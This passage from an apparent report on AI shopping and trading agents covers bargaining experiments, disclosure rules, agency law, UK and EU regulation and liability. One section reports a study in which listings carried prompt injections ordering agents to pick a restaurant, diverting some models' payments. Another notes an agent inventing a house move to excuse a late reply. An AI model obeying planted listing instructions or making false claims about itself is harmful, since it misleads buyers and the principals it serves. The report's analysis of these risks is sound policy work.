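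People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both parties. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a weak agent that way.

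The sample was small, self-selected and drawn from one company's staff, and most of the deals were hypothetical. Programs also did all the bargaining on people's behalf, so the experiment did not test how a person bargaining directly would fare against Opus.

It does show a difficulty for enforcement, because many markets rely on customers to complain and these customers saw nothing to complain about. To enforce a norm of equal treatment, the operator would need to compare prices across traders, much as Anthropic did. The operator could also publish recent sale prices for similar goods so that each principal can judge their agent's work, but the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiments colluded more when all of them could see past prices.

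The market could instead replace bargaining with posted prices, which are the same for every buyer, like the labels in North's shop. This protects buyers from more skilled negotiators but prevents deals that depend on haggling, such as a low price for a bicycle with a faulty latch. A market could also give every trader the same agent, as in the all-Opus runs. That equalizes skill but makes everyone depend on one supplier's model and its faults.

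### Must a machine say that it is one?

Disclosing the presence of robots is the only machine-specific rule that researchers have tested directly on people. De Luca and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran 18 sessions of a double auction. Six sessions had only human traders, six had robots that the researchers did not mention to the people, and six had robots that they did mention. The markets with undisclosed robots were less efficient than both those with disclosed robots and those with only humans.

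The robots traded in both kinds of session, so it is hard to separate the effect of their trading from the effect of people's beliefs about them. *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018) isolated the effect of those beliefs, using a design described in full in a 2015 working paper. Farjam and Kirchkamp recruited 216 men, mostly students, and divided them into 36 markets of six traders. An asset paid a random dividend averaging 24 units in each of 15 rounds, so it was worth 15 × 24 = 360 units at the start and 24 fewer after each round. Traders had a table of these values, but prices in such experiments usually rise far above them and then crash.

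The researchers told one group that all the traders were people. They told a second group that a program might be trading. A third group did have one, so this was true as far as the second group could know. The first two groups contained only people, so any difference between them had to come from what they expected. Prices rose less above the asset's value in the group that thought a program might be present. The researchers put the odds that the effect was real at 20,000 to 1.

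The researchers could only speculate about the reason for this effect. People may get less excited when they think they are trading against a machine, or they may expect it to trade rationally and so not count on selling to it at an inflated price. All participants had also seen a word cloud of how earlier participants expected a trading program to behave, and a different description of the program might have produced a different effect.

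Other results are less encouraging. Leal and Hanaki (2018), among others, found that announcing the possible presence of robots did not improve prices. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* describes an experiment in which participants could launch, stop and replace their own robots while also trading by hand. They knew that robots were available, yet bubbles were as large and frequent as in markets with only manual trading. Early on, these markets also had sudden crashes and price surges that manual markets did not. Disclosure is inexpensive and probably helps people judge what they are dealing with, but regulators can't rely on it to calm a market.

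Disclosure can also mean several things. Farjam and Kirchkamp tested a general notice that a program *might* be present. A stricter norm would require a label on each artificial trader. Buyers could then see which offers come from a program, but manipulators could also see which traders to target.

Neither would stop an agent from making things up. In Project Deal, one agent apologized for a late reply by saying life had been busy since the move to a new home. The remark misled nobody because everyone knew the traders were programs. In a hybrid market, an invented hardship could win a discount from a sympathetic seller. Preventing this requires a separate prohibition on false claims about oneself or one's principal, which can apply to people too.

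### Who can be fooled?

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether dishonest businesses could attract customers' agents. They added different kinds of text to a business's description: invented awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injections, which are written to look like instructions to the agent. In one injection, they wrote that customers' agents must always choose a restaurant called Poblano Palate.

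Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection. Injections often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews also misled the small models.

A ban on false statements covers the invented awards, whether a person or a machine reads them. It does not clearly cover an instruction to choose Poblano Palate, which makes no claim about the food and which a human diner would ignore or find odd. Markets with artificial buyers therefore also need a norm against listings that contain instructions to a trader's software. This norm would apply to both human and artificial sellers, even though it protects only machines.

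People need a different kind of protection. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary of work by four UK regulators, an agent that adapts to its user can use personal data to steer that user towards a worse deal that earns somebody else more. The user may never see the offers the agent passed over. A matching norm would require the agent to disclose any commercial interest behind a recommendation. A human salesperson on commission raises the same worry, but knows much less about each customer.

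### One rulebook or two?

The first argument for identical rules is convenience. Bansal and colleagues designed their market so that people and programs could search, negotiate and pay in the same way, though they have not yet tested it with people. Identical rules also remove the need to find out whether each trader is a person or a program, which is often unclear. In the Melbourne experiment, for example, a participant could trade by hand one moment and by robot the next. If programs faced stricter rules, their owners could evade them by having a person click "buy" whenever the program recommended it. Established traders might also use special rules for machines to keep out cheaper competitors, which is the sort of thing North warned about.

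Many ordinary rules work only because people are slow and get tired, so the same rule can have a different effect when machines trade. A market may let traders withdraw an offer at any time, because a person will do so only a few times a day. A program could post and withdraw thousands of offers an hour, and nobody could tell which were serious. A market can also require machines to do things that would be unreasonable to ask of people, such as logging every message and the reason for every purchase.

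Defenders of a single rulebook can answer that most such rules need not mention machines. A limit of 20 withdrawals an hour applies to everyone but restricts only programs. Batch auctions and minimum response times work the same way, and an owner gains nothing by hiding a program behind a person. This approach seems better wherever the problem is a trader's conduct, because conduct appears in the market's records, while a trader's claim to be human has to be taken on trust.

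A few norms are left that have to name machines. A duty to disclose that one is a program makes no sense for a person, and neither does a duty to show which principal has authorized the program to trade, unless the person is also acting for someone else. Tomic and colleagues' notation can accommodate these as an extra role. The revised framework lets one agent hold several roles, so a designer could ground Nao as both Buyer and ArtificialTrader and add a norm such as:

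Must: (ArtificialTrader, Disclose, Notice)

The norms of the sale stay the same when machines join the market, but a new norm applies to an extra role. When two people trade, nobody plays that role, so the new norm is automatically satisfied. The weak point is the grounding, which assigns participants to roles, because an owner can escape the duty by registering a program as a person, and the formal check will not detect this.

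### Would people let a machine buy for them?

How much of this will matter depends on how many people let an AI agent buy for them, and surveys suggest that most are still reluctant. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarises two findings that the UK regulators cited in their 2026 report on consumers and AI. In one survey, 66 per cent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trusted it to place an order. In another, 60 per cent said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake. The summary does not identify the surveys or give their sample sizes or question wording, so these figures are a rough guide.

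Other surveys also find that shoppers trust AI more for advice than for purchases, but the size of the gap varies. The software company ChannelEngine surveyed 4,500 online shoppers in the US and four European countries and found that 17 per cent trusted AI enough to complete a purchase (Georgia CEO, *Only 17% of Consumers Trust AI Enough to Complete a Purchase*, 2026). In a UK survey covered by IT Brief UK, 74 per cent of AI users found its recommendations useful, and 41 per cent said they would trust it with a whole shopping trip, from search to payment. In the US, the marketing company Quad found that 39 per cent trusted agents with everyday purchases and 34 per cent were comfortable with larger ones (Russell, *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*).

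The figures probably vary from 11 to 41 per cent partly because of who answered and what they thought they were agreeing to. People who already use AI are likely to trust it more than shoppers in general, and buying milk is a smaller commitment than "placing an order". Companies that sell to retailers also paid for some of the research.

How much people say they trust AI agents may change once they have used them. In Project Deal, agents bought and sold people's real belongings without consulting them, and 46 per cent of those asked afterwards said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were employees of the company that makes the agent, and each had received $100 to spend.

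The conditions that people attach to delegation may matter more than the percentages. Three-quarters of Quad's respondents would trust an agent less if brands paid to influence its recommendations. Respondents to the UK regulators wanted to approve purchases in advance, set spending limits and be able to switch the agent off. A buyer who insists on approving each purchase can trade only at human speed. Where the first acceptable bid wins, that buyer will often lose to people who let their agents act alone, which gives buyers a reason to supervise less. In a batch auction, the same buyer has until the interval closes to approve.

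## Who sets the rules for machine traders, and who answers for a breach?

Suppose a shopper lets a program buy batteries without her approval, and it orders €500 worth when she wanted about €100 worth. The order can still satisfy every norm of the formal sale, because her program pays and the seller delivers. Whether she has to accept it is a legal question that depends on whose act the order was.

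### The program that spent too much

In the law of agency, one person (the agent) can commit another (the principal) to a contract by acting within the authority the principal has given. JJ Shaw applies the English version of these rules to a real purchase. Jesse Pollak, who runs a blockchain called Base, posted that he wanted some pizza and tagged an AI agent called Luna. Luna ordered $50 worth through another AI agent. Pollak had not specified the type, vendor, quantity or price.

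An agent's authority can be express, as when the user's agreement with the provider allows orders up to a stated value. It can also be implied, and a court may then ask what a reasonable person in the user's position would have expected. Shaw asks whether Pollak would have expected the agent to spend $50 without checking with him, or $200. If the agent exceeded its authority, the contract may not bind him, and the vendor has to deal with the refund. He could still ratify the purchase by adopting it afterwards, but only if he knew all the material facts. English law also protects a seller who relies on apparent authority. If the user led the seller to believe the agent could spend $200, a private instruction to stop at $50 makes no difference.

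These rules assume that the agent is a legal person, which a program is not. Shaw therefore considers whether the company that provides the program could be the agent. The alternative is to treat the program as the user's tool. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, does this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The commission adopted the text in July 2024, and it has legal force only in countries that enact it. Its main rules are:

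- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have no agreement, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected result is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution.
- Using an automated system does not, on its own, excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

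Under these rules, the €500 order is the shopper's own act, although other law decides the consequences. An optional article lets her out of the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A seller has little reason to question an order for €500 worth of batteries, but €50,000 worth for a private household would look like a mistake. The article therefore protects her better against absurd orders than against moderate overspending.

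*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows how hard it can be to decide what a seller knew when a program makes the sale. Both sides traded cryptocurrency by computer. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for times when market data ran short. A fault at Quoine, which ran the exchange, then cut off the exchange's price data, and its software made other customers buy ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

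The majority held that the court should consider what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price believing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach. Lord Mance dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. UNCITRAL's optional article doesn't specify when the other party must have the knowledge, so a court applying it could face the same disagreement.

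The majority's approach also relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin asks whether a user intends terms that an autonomous system sets by its own "judgement". It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. "I want some pizza" is an example of such an instruction. The Model Law also covers non-deterministic systems, but it only prevents a court from rejecting a contract *merely* because no person was involved. Scholz's objection is about the vagueness of the instruction, so a buyer could probably still raise it.

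### Rules in the making

UK regulators have so far relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026, the authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on personal AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), their shared body. According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to such agents and how the four authorities will work together. Lewis Silkin quotes the statement's central point about liability, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

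The competition authority had already given businesses more specific guidance in March. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop is therefore responsible if its refund agent wrongly turns a customer away. Fines can reach 10 per cent of annual global turnover. The guidance is less helpful when the agent works for the customer, because a shopper is not a business that deploys staff.

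The financial regulator has started to consider that case from the position of firms that deal with a customer's agent. It expects them to work out how they will recognize the agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would then take on. A bank that accepted the €500 payment might have to refund it if the shopper had never authorized it.

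DRCF (2026) records that the four regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November about the agents and what the regulators expect of firms. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the regulators want firms to meet the legal requirements before launch and to check later changes against them. By then, Meta had prepared Muse, its assistant that can shop, for the UK. On 24 November, the competition authority confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and the data protection authority said Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

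Russia's economy ministry has drafted a strategy for digital platforms up to 2036 that would define the legal status of transactions software agents make for users, according to Sostav. The government would also decide how to identify the agents, their operators and their users, and whether the buyer, the marketplace or the developer answers for mistakes. It would test the agents under an experimental legal regime, and a working group would write rules for outside agents on trading platforms by 2030.

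An association of online sellers asked for similar rules in a letter to the prime minister dated 1 December 2026. According to Vedomosti's *Продавцы маркетплейсов предложили урегулировать торговлю через ИИ-агентов*, the association wants limits on agents' authority, a division of liability, and equal access to buyers for all sellers. The government has promised only to consider the letter. Both Russian documents list the issues a law would have to settle, but neither specifies who should be liable.

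### What financial markets already require

Lawmakers do not have to start from nothing, because the EU has applied detailed rules to trading programs since January 2018. They come from a directive on financial markets called MiFID II and its technical standards, and they cover programs that set the price, timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Several of the duties resemble parts of the formal models:

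| Duty | Who carries it out | Nearest equivalent in the formal models |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator and the trading venue of algorithmic trading | Trading firm | Grounding, which records who plays which role |
| Mark an algorithm's orders and identify the algorithm | Trading firm, under the venue's rules | An extra role for artificial traders |
| Test a program before use and after a substantial update | Trading firm, partly in the venue's test environment | Checking admissibility and sample trajectories |
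| Block orders beyond set limits on price or size | Trading firm and venue | Regimentation |
| Monitor trading in real time and raise alerts within five seconds | Trading firm | Monitor |
| Cancel all unexecuted orders in an emergency | Trading firm and venue | Suspension |
| Fine a firm or withdraw its licence | Regulator | Ladder of sanctions |

High-frequency firms must also hold a licence and keep a time-ordered record of their orders for five years.

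The main difference from the formal models is that the program has no duties. A designated person at the firm has to approve each program before it goes live. The firm, which has a licence and capital to lose, remains fully responsible for the program's faults even if it bought the software from someone else.

The rules put so much weight on stopping a program because a faulty one can lose money very quickly. In 2012, before these rules existed, a software error cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US regulator later fined the firm $12 million. An emergency stop limits such losses but can't reverse them, because it cancels only the orders that nobody has yet accepted.

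The same duties would be hard to apply to shopping agents. Stock exchanges deal in standard products and keep a complete electronic record, and their members are professional firms. A household can't run stress tests or watch for alerts within five seconds, so those duties would have to fall on the company that supplies its agent. Testing would also reveal less about a language-model agent than about a conventional trading program, since a new message from a seller can lead the agent to do something no test covered. Spending limits and an emergency stop would be easier to apply because they don't depend on predicting what the agent will do.

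### Names, limits and money at stake

A market can impose a sanction large enough to deter a breach only if it knows who acted, has a record of what they did, and can take something from them. A financial firm's licence and records meet most of these needs. Markets that admit agents from anywhere need other means, and the main proposals are agent identifiers, payment mandates, registration, and deposits or insurance.

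*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes an internet-wide network of agents built around software called OpenClaw, and lists several technical standards for identifying agents and letting them pay one another. One standard uses decentralized identifiers, which an agent's owner controls with a cryptographic key instead of relying on a central registry. Such an identifier proves that a message came from whoever holds the key, but not who that is. Moltbook, a social network for agents, suffered a breach that exposed 1.5 million of the secret tokens that programs use to prove their identity. A thief with a trader's token could cheat under its name, and the trader's owner would be blamed even if the log was accurate. Markets therefore need a way to cancel stolen keys and to trace each identifier to a principal. A registry could keep the principal's name confidential and release it only in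 a dispute.

**Payment mandates.** A payment mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in 2025, uses them to show that a user authorized a purchase. The shopper could sign a mandate for batteries worth up to €100 before Friday, and the payment provider would reject the €500 order. The limit has to apply to the total:

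amount already spent + price of the new order ≤ limit

If it applied only to each order, the agent could buy €90 worth of batteries five times.

A mandate also helps with the legal questions by replacing a guess about implied authority with an express limit. A seller who can read the mandate can't claim not to have known that a larger order was a mistake. The mandate doesn't protect the buyer from a bad purchase within the limit. According to the law firm Wiggin, the UK regulators suggest asking for fresh consent during the purchase to address this, though it slows the buyer down.

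**Registration.** Russia's draft strategy would identify agents, operators and users, and the EU already requires financial firms to notify regulators. A national register works less well for programs that people run on their own computers. Ruan cites more than 135,000 publicly exposed OpenClaw installations in 82 countries. No single government could register them all, but a marketplace could refuse entry to any agent without a registered owner.

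Insurance would cost small traders less than a large deposit. If one agent in a thousand causes an €8,000 loss each year, the average cost is €8 per agent plus the insurer's expenses, while a deposit that covered the loss would tie up €8,000 for every agent. Insurance compensates the injured party reliably, but it weakens the deterrent because the insurer pays for the breach. Insurers can restore some of the deterrent by charging careless owners more or refusing to cover deliberate fraud. But they need a history of claims to set those prices, and a newly released model has none.

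### Who should bear the loss?

Making the principal liable is the simplest rule for the other party, who needs to find only one person. The principal chose to use the program, set its task, and benefits when it performs well. UNCITRAL's default rule attributes the program's acts to the user for a similar practical reason, to ensure that someone is responsible for them. The difficulty, as UNCITRAL acknowledges in its own guide, is that people increasingly use systems run by third parties and have limited control over how these work. A business can compare suppliers, negotiate terms and buy insurance, but a shopper can usually do little except stop using the program.

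Developers have the control that shoppers lack and can protect every user with one correction, but they don't choose the task or the budget. If they had to pay for every unwanted purchase, users would have little reason to set a limit or read a confirmation. It may also be unclear who the developer is, because different companies may train the language model, build the shopping agent and supply the tool that places the order. According to the UK commentary on Mondaq, most contracts for AI systems still promise that the system will behave as specified, and lawyers now have to distinguish between what a system was told to do and what it chose to do. A developer could reasonably accept liability for an agent that ignored a €100 limit but reject it for one that was told to buy "plenty of batteries".

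A marketplace sees both sides of a sale and may hold the payment, so it can often stop or reverse a loss more cheaply than anyone else. But if it had to pay for every breach, it would have a strong reason to exclude newcomers and agents from rival companies. The sellers who wrote to the Russian government already fear new barriers between them and their customers. Marketplace liability also wouldn't cover agents that find each other and trade directly, as they can in the network Ruan describes.

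The last candidate is the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A victim could then claim from the robot's own fund without proving who was at fault. But the robot has only the money people give it. If an owner puts €1,000 into the fund and the robot causes a €10,000 loss, the victim bears the other €9,000, while the owner who profited from the robot pays nothing more. Companies create a similar risk, but they have directors whom a court can disqualify or imprison.

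Existing law has not moved in this direction. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline denied liability for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it and ordered the airline to pay. UNCITRAL's guide likewise describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, and avoids the word "decision" for what they do.

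According to Lewis Silkin, respondents to the UK regulators generally wanted to share responsibility along the supply chain and give consumers a simple way to complain. Both aims can be met if one party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Between businesses, the principal could pay first. UNCITRAL's text leaves room for this because it does not affect a user's claims against the supplier of a system. For consumers, a fairer division would make the shopper responsible for purchases within the limits she set and the agent's provider responsible for any others, since the provider is better placed to enforce those limits.

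### Who may change the rules?

The formal models contain norms for traders but no rules for changing those norms. The legal philosopher Hart argued that a legal system also needs rules of change, which determine who can make and repeal other rules. Such a rule could take Searle's "counts as" form. For example, a notice that the operator publishes 30 days in advance counts as an amendment to the schedule of fines.

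Platforms can change their rules fastest. UNCITRAL's text lets a platform's terms settle attribution, liability and disclosure, as long as the traders have agreed to them and the terms stay within mandatory law. Businesses can also write their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. But a small seller who depends on one marketplace can't do much about its terms except leave, so North's warning that powerful people write rules in their own interest applies here.

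An agent's supplier can also change what the rules permit by updating its product. The Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that lets an outside agent check an order's status but wants to decide separately whether the agent may request refunds. If the contract gives the supplier a general right to update its service, the retailer may have no say. The contract therefore has to specify which new functions need the retailer's approval, much as an EU trading firm has to approve a substantial update before use.

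Public law can bind a platform that would prefer different rules, and people affected by it can challenge it in court or vote out the government that made it. But it is much slower. UNCITRAL began exploratory research on the subject in 2018 and produced a text six years later, which countries then had to enact. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, explains that the UK's data protection authority plans to publish guidance on consumer agents in spring 2027. Muse will have been available for months by then. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, argues that a government that waits hands the initiative to large technology companies. He is concerned with agents that use public services, and he doesn't want the government to inherit rules for them that companies developed for shopping.

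Ruan proposes designing institutions for agent societies directly. He starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four, and then into four again, to produce a checklist of 64 items that includes law-making, courts and graduated sanctions. He found public evidence in the OpenClaw network for at most 19 per cent of these items, or about 12. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure. He found almost no active governance, and nothing that connected the separate institutions.

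The figure depends heavily on the checklist. One researcher scored each item as either present or absent, and another theory of society would produce a different list. Parsons's theory also assumes that societies tend to hold together, whereas a trading program may treat every institution as an obstacle to get around. Ruan accepts this objection and presents the list as a specification for designers, not a prediction of how agents will behave.

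A law-making body for agents would also have to decide who votes. If each agent had a vote, an owner could win any election by starting enough copies. Giving each principal one vote would prevent this, but only if the register identified each principal uniquely. Weighting votes by money at stake would not require a register of people, but it would let the richest traders set the fines for everyone else. In Ruan's design, human values constrain the rules agents must follow, so people have the final say, but the design does not specify which people.
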